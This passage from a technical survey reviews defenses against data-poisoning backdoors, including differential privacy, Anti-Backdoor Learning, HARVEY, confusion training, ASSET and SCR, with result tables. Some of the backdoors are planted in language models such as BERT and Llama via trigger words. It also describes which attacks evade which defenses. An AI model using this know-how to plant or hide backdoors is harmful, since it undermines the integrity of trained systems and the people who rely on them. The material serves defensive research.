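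The median was 9.2 at ε = 2 and rose to 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so stronger privacy made the result worse. Clipping without noise did better, reducing vulnerability in 45% to 60% of cases at every bound tested except the tightest. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that differential privacy itself is not a defense and that earlier successes probably came from clipping.

Their measure doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the attack, because it counts any increase in the target's loss. A private model that fits the target badly even without poison also scores above 1. They reply that it makes no difference to the user whether poison or privacy causes an error. It does matter for a detector that ranks samples by loss, because clean samples that private training fits badly become false alarms. Oprea and Jagielski found that these are mostly the samples an attacker can most easily target. On MNIST,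 the correlation between a sample's accuracy under private training and the logarithm of the damage from one poisoned sample was −0.83.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found a similar pattern with PATE, another private training method. PATE divides the data among many "teacher" networks (here 200), whose votes label public images for training a "student" network. Noise in the votes provides the privacy. PATE resisted backdoors best without noise, when the student learned only from images on which enough teachers agreed. Splitting the data weakens the backdoor in each teacher, and the threshold discards images on which too few teachers agree, but neither step provides privacy.

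Noise plays a larger role in experiments on text. Xu and colleagues added the phrase "differential privacy" to less than 0.5% of the training texts and gave those texts the wrong label. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against BERT, a widely used language model, on three classification tasks.

| Task | Clipping only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% |
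| Encyclopedia topics | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% |
| Types of question | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% |

The columns use the same clipping bound and noise level, so clipping alone might have done better with a tighter bound. With a smaller convolutional network, clipping alone cut attack success on encyclopedia topics from 94.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell by half a point. The effect of clipping therefore depends on the model and the bound.

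Hong and colleagues found that an attacker can overcome clipping by adding more poisoned samples. They tested attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen input, without a trigger. On a dataset of shoppers' purchases, clipping raised the average number of poisoned samples needed from 1.1 to 5.4, but the attack still succeeded in at least 94.7% of cases. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7.1%, but also cut the model's accuracy by about three quarters.

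Attackers can also design their samples to account for clipping. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) developed poisoning attacks to measure how much privacy DP-SGD provides in practice. Oprea and Jagielski describe these attacks as clipping-aware and say it is unclear how well clipping would withstand them.

### Color photographs

DP-SGD performed much worse on photographs than on digits. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested it on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 5% of each dataset poisoned. They tuned it for each attack and reported the best result.

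| Dataset | Trigger | Clean accuracy, ordinary → DP-SGD | Attack success, ordinary → DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small square | 94.9% → 44.2% | 100% → 14.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Faint overlay | 94.1% → 53.1% | 98.3% → 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Slight warping | 94.3% → 52.1% | 98.6% → 39.8% |
| ImageNet | Logo | 80.2% → 51.4% | 90.5% → 25.4% |
| ImageNet | Faint overlay | 82.1% → 55.1% | 95.6% → 84.2% |
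| ImageNet | Slight warping | 81.0% → 20.7% | 96.2% → 54.1% |

Huang and colleagues were comparing DP-SGD with their own method, but other tests gave similar results. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) tests DP-SGD at several noise levels on CIFAR-10. At a noise level of 0.05, clean accuracy was 79.2% and the patch attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time. At 0.2, attack success fell to 10.9%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 55.9%. With no noise, the networks ended at chance accuracy, so these tests provide no evidence about clipping alone. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used DP-SGD against an attack without a trigger. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20%.

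These studies measured the trained network's accuracy and the attack's success, not how well the network's losses ranked the samples. Still, low accuracy makes detection harder. A network that is 44.2% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images would misclassify roughly 26,500 of the 47,500 clean training images, assuming similar accuracy on the training data. The 2,500 poisoned images would have to stand out from these errors to be detected.

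Starting from a pretrained network avoids much of the loss in accuracy. Razmi and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layers on CIFAR-10. With 10% of one class poisoned, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept attack success at or below 1% and reached 88.7% clean accuracy, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. The outcome still depended on the noise, the clipping bound, the optimizer and the learning rate, which they think explains why earlier studies disagreed. With a low learning rate, strong noise and a tight bound, DP-SGD could even help the backdoor. They suspect that the network barely learned the ordinary images in those cases but still learned the repetitive trigger.

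High loss can also reveal poison without differential privacy. Huang and colleagues' own method first trains most of the network without any labels, so it can't associate the trigger with the target class. It then freezes those layers and trains the last ones with labels. A poisoned image with a changed label lies close to images of its true class, so it has a high loss. The method treats the half of the data with the lowest loss as trustworthy and continues training with only those labels. Against the small-square trigger on CIFAR-10, it reached 92.4% clean accuracy and 1.0% attack success.

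### A language model with three billion parameters

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model they adapted to classify 67,349 short texts by sentiment. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random position in some of the texts and gave all of these the same label. The table shows attack success, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned texts | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
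|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Clean accuracy was at most 2 points below the clean baseline of 95.8% at ε = 8, and up to 7.6 points below it at ε = 1. With this loss of accuracy, DP-SGD removes almost the entire backdoor when 67 texts are poisoned, but has almost no effect when 3,367 are. On MNIST, though, it had suppressed a backdoor with 3,000 poisoned images. This may be because the poisoned texts all teach the model one rule, while the MNIST images were spread over ten.

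Waheed and colleagues attribute the decline to the weaker guarantee for groups of records. They cite Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), whose *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* showed that private training resists an attacker who can poison only a few records. If the attacker wants to minimize a positive quantity, k poisoned records can reduce it by a factor of at most e^(kε). This bound fits the trend but is too loose to account for the protection. At ε = 1, it permits a tenfold reduction with only three poisoned records. With 67, it permits a factor of about 10²⁹, yet DP-SGD stopped nearly the whole attack. Ma and colleagues also found that private training resisted poisoning better than their theory predicted. More refined analyses can certify individual predictions against a limited number of changes, as *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective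 on Differential Privacy* (2026) does for small image datasets.

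## Separating samples by how fast the model learns them

DP-SGD keeps a network from learning rare patterns, so the poisoned samples keep a high loss. In ordinary training, by contrast, a network usually fits the poisoned samples first, so they have the lowest loss early on, as Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) observe in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Their method of the same name (ABL) isolates a few of these samples and then trains the network to forget what it learned from them.

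### How quickly networks learn a trigger

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and trained a small Wide ResNet on each version. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for attacks that succeeded more often and when more of the images were poisoned.

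Li and colleagues argue that networks learn the backdoor faster because it is the easier task. A network needs many epochs to learn what birds and trucks look like, because some photographs are hard, while the trigger is one simple rule repeated in thousands of samples. They consider this a basic weakness of backdoor attacks, since a trigger that is hard to learn either works less well or needs more poisoned samples.

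An earlier method by Shen and Sanghavi (2019) assumed the reverse, that networks fit clean samples first. Li and colleagues respond that the earlier experiments covered only simple BadNets attacks. This does not resolve the disagreement, because BadNets was among the attacks that Li and colleagues' own network learned within two epochs.

### When poison has a high loss and when it has a low one

A classifier's loss on one sample is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the sample's label. The table shows invented but typical values for a network that sorts traffic signs into three classes. Before training, the network gives each label a probability of about one third, so the loss is about 1.10.

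| Epoch | Genuine speed-limit sign | Stickered stop sign, easy trigger | Stickered stop sign, hard trigger | Stickered stop sign, training with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

With clipping, the network learns to recognize stop signs but not the sticker, so the probability it gives the false label "speed limit" falls to 3% by epoch 20. In ordinary training with an easy trigger, that probability is 95% after two epochs. The two methods do not contradict each other, because poison has a high loss until the network learns the trigger and usually a low loss soon afterward.

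The hard trigger shows why it matters when the defender measures loss. At epoch 2 the stickered sign still has a high loss, as a labeling error would, so a defender who isolates low-loss samples would pick genuine signs. At epoch 5 stickered and genuine signs have equal loss, so ranking by loss can't separate them. By epoch 100 nearly every sample has a loss close to zero.

Poisoned samples do not always have lower loss than clean ones once the model has learned the trigger. In the MNIST test by Du and colleagues, ranking samples by high loss still found poison better than guessing after ordinary training had planted the backdoor, probably because the network learned the ten separate rules slowly.

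### Isolating one percent and unlearning it

ABL takes 100 epochs in total:

1. Train on all the data for 20 epochs with a modified loss that stops clean samples from reaching a very low value.
2. Isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to improve clean accuracy.
4. In the last 20 epochs, use a very small learning rate to raise the loss on the isolated samples while keeping it low on the rest.

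The modified loss in step 1 is

L = E[sign(l − γ) · l], with γ = 0.5,

where l is the ordinary loss of a sample. Above γ, training lowers a sample's loss as usual. Below γ the sign flips, and training raises the loss again. This holds clean samples near 0.5, where the network gives their labels a probability of about 61%.

Li and colleagues explain that poisoned samples escape this trap because their loss falls so fast. The formula suggests a further reason. A sample pushes on the network's output with a force proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. Once the network is confident about a poisoned sample, the reversed loss therefore hardly reduces that confidence.

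In a BadNets test with 10% poison and no trap, only 26% of the images isolated from CIFAR-10 were poisoned, as were 89% from GTSRB and 21% from a 12-class subset of ImageNet. With the trap, at γ values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, every isolated image was poisoned on all three datasets.

Step 4 minimizes

L = E_rest[l] − E_isolated[l],

so the network ascends the gradient on the isolated samples and descends it on the others. On CIFAR-10, the 500 isolated images are only a tenth of the 5,000 poisoned ones, and the other 4,500 remain in the training data with their false labels. Simply deleting the 500 images and retraining left the attack success rate at 100%, but unlearning them reduced it to 3.0%. Unlearning can work with so few examples because all the poisoned images share one trigger and one label, so breaking the link for some of them weakens it for all.

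### Results of Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, five on GTSRB and four on the ImageNet subset, each with a 10% poisoning rate. The table gives averages over the attacks.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defense → ABL | Clean accuracy, no defense → ABL | Highest attack success with ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% → 7.7% | 83.6% → 84.8% | 29.8% |
| GTSRB | 99.4% → 7.3% | 96.8% → 95.3% | 24.6% |
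| ImageNet subset | 99.6% → 6.0% | 85.5% → 86.9% | 21.4% |

On GTSRB and ImageNet, the hardest attack was Blend, which lays a faint second image over the whole picture. Li and colleagues suspect that such a trigger resembles patterns in clean photographs, which would make it harder to isolate and unlearn. They also used activation clustering and spectral signatures to isolate 1% of the data. Both methods were precise for two attacks with small triggers but did poorly on the other four tested, which have more complex triggers.

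In tests of four attacks, isolating the samples after 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs changed the attack success rate by at most 7 points. Isolating more than about 5% of the data weakened the attacks further but reduced accuracy on clean data.

Because the method needs only a small sample of the poison, it can also work when poison is very common. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL reduced the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, it still stopped BadNets, but Blend succeeded 62% of the time, and an attack that uses a different trigger for each image succeeded 69% of the time.

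### Features learned without labels

The decoupling defense of Huang and colleagues also treats a high loss as a sign of poison, but it trains most of the network without labels instead of using clipping or noise. It does this with SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to represent the two copies similarly and different images differently. The random alterations also damage the trigger.

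Huang and colleagues then train the last layers with labels, using a loss function from research on mislabeled data to widen the gap in loss between clean and poisoned samples. They remove the labels from the half of the samples with the highest loss, keep the images, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves. They do not try to separate clean and poisoned samples exactly.

They tested which steps matter by leaving some of them out. These are the results for BadNets on CIFAR-10:

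| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 100% |
| Features learned with labels, other steps unchanged | 93.7% | 100% |
| Features learned without labels, only the last layers trained afterward | 82.3% | 5.1% |
| Full method | 92.4% | 1.0% |

Most of the protection therefore comes from the label-free features, and the final fine-tuning recovers most of the lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that optimized the trigger so that poisoned images would cluster together even without labels. It succeeded only 1.0% of the time, probably because the attacker had to design the trigger for one network and the defender trained a separate one from a new random initialization.

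*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) provides independent support for label-free features. Dey and Islam studied FLIP, an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves the training images unchanged. Their detector counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbors carry a different label. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the detector's AUROC was 54.6% with representations from the poisoned network and 96.7% with those from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels.

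The detector reached an AUROC of 99.5% when the same network was trained on correct labels. So it failed on the poisoned network because that network had fitted the false labels, not because training used labels at all. However, good detection did not always remove the backdoor. The best label-free filter Dey and Islam tested left about a quarter of the attack in place for three of four class pairs.

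Clean-label poison is harder for the decoupling defense to find, because its labels are correct and don't cause a high loss. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), the half of the data that the defense set aside contained 50.5% of the clean-label poison, about as much as a random half would, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of at most 0.3% for this type of attack, with less poison. When Zhao and Wressnegger repeated their test in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), the success rate averaged only 3.9% over five runs. Neither of their papers explains the difference.

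On Tiny ImageNet, the defense set aside only 0.4% to 4.1% of the relabeled poison in the 2025 tests, far less than the roughly 50% expected in a random half, so the poison must have had an unusually low loss. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning good features on this dataset. The amount of poison probably contributed. The target class held 10,000 poisoned images and at most 500 clean ones, while each of the other 199 classes had fewer than 500 images. A classifier with weak features would often guess the largest class, which is the label on the poisoned images.

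### Learning the backdoor on purpose

After ordinary training, most poisoned samples have a low loss, but so do many easy clean ones, so any fixed loss threshold either misses poison or discards clean data. To address this, Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, HARVEY, trains a reference network to learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible and little else, so that clean samples end up with a high loss.

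It scores each sample with the reverse cross-entropy, C(1 − p), where C is a constant. This puts samples in exactly the same order as the ordinary loss −ln p, since both fall as p rises. Its advantage is a fixed range from 0 to C, so a threshold of C/2 always means p = 50%. (The paper's numerical threshold doesn't match its stated constant, but this has no effect on the rule.)

In one test, Zhao and Wressnegger replaced the score with the ordinary loss and a threshold of 5.0, and clean accuracy under the Blend attack fell from 93.4% to 87.8%. With that threshold, a sample counts as poison whenever the model gives its label a probability above 0.7%. The comparison therefore shows the harm of a badly chosen threshold more than a benefit of the new score.

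The method runs as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs and select the half with the lowest loss. If 10% of the data is poison and nearly all of it falls in this half, its share there is almost 20%.
2. Start a new reference network and train it on the selected samples for 10 epochs, using ABL's loss trap with γ = 0.01.
3. For one epoch, raise the loss on the presumed clean samples that the network classifies correctly.
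4. Score the whole dataset and treat every sample with p above 50% as suspicious.
5. Select the half of the suspicious samples with the lowest loss, and add a few samples from any class that has almost disappeared.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the reference network has gone through 20 rounds.
7. Apply a final filter to the suspicious samples and train a new network on the clean data.

Each round gives the reference network a purer set of poisoned samples, which improves the next split. Without unlearning, clean accuracy under WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly, fell from 93.6% to 80.9%, and attack success rose from 1.2% to 8.1%.

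The final filter recovers clean images that were wrongly marked as suspicious. By the last round, the network is so biased toward the backdoor that it also flags most clean images of the target class. The network from the first round has still learned enough about ordinary images to separate these from the poisoned ones. The filter uses it to score the suspicious samples again and returns those with a high loss to the clean data. Zhao and Wressnegger found that using a network from a later round, such as the ninth, returned fewer clean images and so lowered clean accuracy.

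For the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, the procedure removed all 5,000 poisoned images and about 2,160 clean ones. Over six attacks with the same ResNet, it removed an average of 99.7% of the poisoned samples, and at least 98.5% in each attack. The next table gives averages over the six attacks.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, no defense → HARVEY | Attack success with ABL | Attack success with HARVEY |
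|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93.7% → 93.6% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small wide ResNet | 89.6% → 88.9% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 97.3% → 96.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | 57.0% → 57.1% | 17.0% | 0.1% |

HARVEY took 57 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 31 for ordinary training and more than 19 hours for the decoupling defense. Zhao and Wressnegger tried to defeat HARVEY by filling part of the dataset with copies of one clean image, which a network learns as easily as a trigger. Attack success stayed below 2.6%, but clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%.

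*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a related defense that adds a shortcut branch to the network to learn the backdoor's easy association between trigger and label. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in the original branch and stayed at 100% in the shortcut branch.

### Slow triggers and easy clean images

HARVEY's near-perfect results did not extend to all attacks. In their 2026 comparison, Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and ran each defense five times. The table shows the average attack success rate, with the standard deviation where it exceeds 10 points. The last column shows results for their newer method, ABCS.

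| Attack | ABL | Decoupling | HARVEY | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Blend | 35.0% (± 38.2) | 7.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 60.0% (± 48.8) | 2.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| A different trigger for each image | 3.1% | 99.8% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 41.4% (± 51.2) | 96.7% | 39.6% (± 51.0) | 3.0% |
| Adaptive Blend | 62.4% | 6.1% | 75.4% | 5.7% |

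A standard deviation of about 50 points means that a defense worked almost completely in some runs and failed almost completely in others, so single-run results, which are common in this field, can be very misleading. Adaptive Blend is also difficult because each poisoned training image contains only parts of a faint overlay, which gives the network less to learn from. The attacker makes the overlay stronger at test time.

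ABCS discards some clean data to remove the poison. It measures the network's uncertainty about each sample by the entropy −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. After 10 epochs of ordinary training, ABCS averages this value over 40 more and keeps only the samples with the highest averages, about 55% of CIFAR-10. The discarded samples include nearly all the poison and many easy clean images. A new network trained on the kept samples had the same average clean accuracy as one trained on the full dataset, 94.4%.

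The averaging matters because single-epoch results vary a lot from run to run and the gap in uncertainty shrinks late in training. In each epoch, ABCS also trains the network toward less certain labels on the most uncertain samples, which widens the gap for triggers it learns slowly. Some poison still gets through, including about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images under Adaptive Blend.

Easy clean images are a particular problem for ABL, which isolates and unlearns 1% of the data even if none of it is poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger measured accuracies of 83.4% with ABL, 93.8% with HARVEY and 94.6% with ordinary training. On clean Tiny ImageNet, ABL reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 37.5%. Li and colleagues had found a drop of less than one percentage point on clean CIFAR-10 with their smaller network.

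Very small amounts of poison cause the same problem. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL isolates 500 images, the same number as are poisoned, and Li and colleagues still measured attack success rates between 0% and 13%. They report no defense results below 1% poisoning, though they note that some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If there are 50, at least 450 of the 500 isolated images must be clean, and unlearning them lowers accuracy. The network also learns the trigger more slowly from fewer examples, which shrinks the early gap in loss that ABL relies on.

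## Detection with a small set of trusted samples

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and most of the other detectors described above need no trusted data, because they use the suspect dataset itself to estimate what clean data looks like. This works only if the poison separates from clean data in the network's representations. Attackers can design poison that does not separate, but separation can also fail without any such effort. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which 20% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with the Blend attack. Spectral signatures found 97.7% of the poison when the network was trained from scratch, but only 11.6% when the network was pretrained on ImageNet and only its last layer was retrained. The frozen layers had never learned the trigger, so they did not amplify it.

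A few hundred or thousand samples known to be clean are too few to train an accurate model, but they give the defender an independent reference. The defender can then detect poison by exposing a difference between it and the trusted samples, even if the poison doesn't form a visible group or isn't a minority of its class.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested several detectors on three attacks whose poison is hard to separate. The table gives recall, averaged over three runs. Their own method, confusion training, used 2,000 trusted images.

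| Attack | Dataset | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT | CIFAR-10 | 25.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| TaCT | GTSRB | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Adaptive Patch | CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 0% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| Adaptive Patch | GTSRB | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive Blend | CIFAR-10 | 51.6% | 0% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| Adaptive Blend | GTSRB | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

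In these tests, confusion training flagged 1.5% to 3.5% of the clean images. Spectral signatures did well against TaCT on GTSRB only by also flagging a quarter of the clean images. SPECTRE's zeros on GTSRB may mean it never examined the target class, because Qi and colleagues let it remove images only from the half of the classes that looked most suspicious.

### Confusion training

Confusion training makes ordinary features useless for predicting labels, so that the trigger is almost the only thing that still predicts one. It works as follows:

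1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the usual way, poison included.
2. Train it for 6,000 more steps. Each step combines a batch of suspect samples, with the labels they carry, and a batch of trusted samples with random wrong labels.
3. Rank all suspect samples by their loss and keep those with the lowest loss. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on these, for six rounds in total, while the share kept shrinks from a half to a hundredth of the dataset.
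4. Look for classes that seem to contain two groups. Within these classes, flag every sample whose label the network still predicts.

Step 2 minimizes

L = (1/λ) · l(suspect) + ((λ − 1)/λ) · l(trusted, wrong labels), with λ = 20,

so the wrong labels carry 95% of the weight. In the traffic sign example, a trusted speed-limit sign might carry the label "stop" in one step and "warning" in the next. The network can't memorize labels that keep changing, and because they are always wrong, it ends up doing worse than guessing on clean signs. But no trusted sign has a sticker, so nothing contradicts the link between the sticker and "speed limit". The network therefore misreads most genuine signs and still labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit".

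The trusted images don't need to come with labels, because the network from step 1 is accurate enough on ordinary images to label them. The method uses these labels only to determine which label to avoid.

Repeating the procedure concentrates the poison. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them survive the ranking, their share rises from 0.3% to 30% by the last round, when only 500 images remain.

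Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, the method had a recall of at least 94.2% and a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. Precision was still low against Adaptive Blend on CIFAR-10, where the method found about 144 of 150 poisoned images but also flagged about 1,700 clean ones. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged 2.2% of the images, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.2% after retraining.

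The method did better on the full ImageNet dataset of 1.3 million images. With 5,000 trusted images and 1% poison, it found at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks and flagged only 0.1% of the clean images, so roughly 90% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Qi and colleagues suspect that a larger, harder dataset is more difficult to memorize during the confusion steps.

Confusion training assumes that a network can still learn the trigger when ordinary features no longer help. Recall fell to 86.6% when the false label depended on the original class as well as the trigger, and to 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the whole image. The method gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. This is a minor restriction, because the defender can clean the data with one network and then train a different one on it. On CIFAR-10, the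 procedure took 150 minutes, about twice as long as spectral signatures.

Other researchers got more mixed results. Pan and colleagues gave confusion training 1,000 trusted images. It found at least 95% of the poison in six attacks, but none of the 25 images poisoned by the Narcissus attack. They explain that Narcissus optimizes its trigger to resemble features of the target class, so disrupting those features also disrupts the trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because confusion training reduced attack success from 91% to 10% when Han and colleagues used 500 Narcissus images. The number of poisoned images probably matters too.

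Yang and colleagues gave the method 30 trusted images per class, and it missed all the poison in six of 30 tests. In one of these, Adaptive Blend on CIFAR-10, it flagged 5.6% of the clean images, so it had probably selected the wrong class. Qi and colleagues had reported a recall of 96.2% for the same attack and dataset. The smaller trusted set is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference, since they still found 92.7% of the poison with 250 trusted images, although they used less poison.

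### Opposite goals for trusted and suspect data

ASSET trains a network to lower a loss on the trusted images and raise a loss on the suspect ones. Clean images in the suspect set resemble the trusted images, so the two effects roughly cancel for them. Nothing offsets the increase for poisoned images, which end up with a high loss.

For the trusted images, the loss is the variance of the network's k raw outputs, one for each class:

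L_var = (1/k) · Σ (f_i − f̄)²

The loss is the variance of the network's outputs across the classes, so the outputs (2, 2, 2) give 0 and (6, 0, 0) give 8. Minimizing it pushes the network to give every class the same output, and it requires no labels. For labeled suspect data, Pan and colleagues raise the ordinary classification loss instead. With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same output has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on a clean image, and the loss on poisoned images rises well above that.

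This basic version fails when poison is rare, because most of each suspect batch is clean and raising the loss mainly affects clean images. ASSET therefore filters every batch first. It trains a small second network on the outputs of an ordinary backdoored model to output 0 for trusted images and 1 for suspect ones. Clean images appear in both sets, so their scores stay between 0 and 1, while poisoned images appear only in the suspect set and score close to 1. ASSET then raises the loss only on the images that score closest to 1.

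With 5% patch poison on CIFAR-10, this filter increased recall from 39.0% to 99.5% and reduced the false positive rate from 37.3% to 5.2%. (The paper's main results give 0.55% for what appears to be the same test.)

To choose the final threshold, ASSET sets aside the half of the suspect data with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the losses of the other half and flags every sample whose loss is extremely unlikely under that curve. The defender doesn't have to guess the amount of poison, but it must not exceed half the dataset.

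The next table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, each with 1,000 trusted images.

| Attack | Poison, share of dataset | Confusion training: recall | Confusion training: false positives | ASSET: recall | ASSET: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 99.0% | 3.7% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Blend | 5% | 98.1% | 4.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 10% | 95.8% | 2.6% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| A different trigger for each image | 1% | 96.6% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 0.4% |
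| Clean-label perturbation | 1% | 100% | 9.0% | 96.2% | 0.8% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 1% | 95.2% | 5.4% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.05% | 0% | 5.5% | 92.0% | 0.3% |

ASSET found 23 of the 25 Narcissus images, wrongly flagged about 170 clean ones, and reduced attack success from 99.7% to 9.7%. In ten tests with 25 to 25,000 poisoned images, it never left more than 17 in the data. At 25,000, where poison far outnumbers clean images in the target class, spectral signatures left at least about 8,000 poisoned images and confusion training left all of them. In the pretrained network from the start of this section, ASSET found 99.2% of the poison.

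An attacker who knows the defense can weaken it. When Pan and colleagues gave the attacker the trusted set and every detail of the networks, ASSET's recall ranged from 36% to 98%, depending on the trigger. The patch attack still succeeded 58.3% of the time after the defender removed the flagged images and retrained the network. When the defender used a different type of network from the one the attacker had prepared for, recall was at least 83.4%. However, in one of those seven tests, ASSET also flagged 47.1% of the clean images.

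### Subtracting what clean images explain

SCR, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses labeled trusted images to account for ordinary variation within a class. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records its representations of the suspect and trusted images. For each suspect image, SCR finds the weighted average of trusted representations from the same class that is closest to the image's own representation, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Subtracting this average from the image's representation gives the residual.

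In the first worked example, the genuine speed-limit signs lay between (6, 1) and (8, 3), and the two stickered signs were both at (4, 6). Suppose the four trusted signs lie at (6, 1), (8, 1), (6, 3) and (8, 3). A weighted average of these can reproduce any point in the square they form, so every genuine sign has a residual of zero. The closest point in the square to the stickered signs is (6, 3), so both have a residual of (−2, 3).

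A large residual alone proves little, because 30 trusted images can't cover every unusual speed-limit sign. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals share:

1. In each class, fit two bell-shaped groups to the residuals, one centered on zero and one on an unknown shift u.
2. Mark a class as suspicious if its shift is far larger than that of the typical class.
3. In a suspicious class, score each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u.
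4. Set the threshold from the trusted images, after reconstructing each one from the others.

Yang and colleagues tested SCR with 30 trusted images per class. The second-to-last column shows clean accuracy on the target class after retraining with SCR, and the last column shows it after retraining with exactly the poisoned images removed.

| Dataset | Trusted images | Attacks | Recall | False positive rate | Target-class accuracy, SCR | Target-class accuracy, perfect removal |
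|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 12 | 99.7% | 2.0% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,000 | 9 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 86.3% | 89.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 | 9 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 88.2% |

Recall was at least 98.2% in every test, including 98.6% for Adaptive Blend and 99.8% for TaCT on CIFAR-10. On the unpoisoned datasets, SCR marked no class as suspicious and removed nothing.

The false positive rates are low partly because SCR removes images only from suspicious classes. Against TaCT on CIFAR-10, the rate was 5.9%, or about 2,900 clean images. If all of these came from the target class, SCR discarded more than half of that class's clean images. When Yang and colleagues applied steps 3 and 4 to every class, recall hardly changed, but the average false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. The method therefore depends on step 2, which assumes a single target class. If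 an attacker targeted most of the classes, a large shift would be typical and none of them would stand out.

### Adding confirmed poison

A detector that relies only on trusted clean images has no examples of poisoned ones, so it has to treat any deviation from normal as suspicious. SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses a few images that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. On CIFAR-10 it needs only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

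SAGE compares images with a network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, so the network has never seen the poison. For each suspect image i, the score is a weighted share of poison among the verified images:

ĝ_i = Σ exp(τ · s_ij) · g_j / Σ exp(τ · s_ij)

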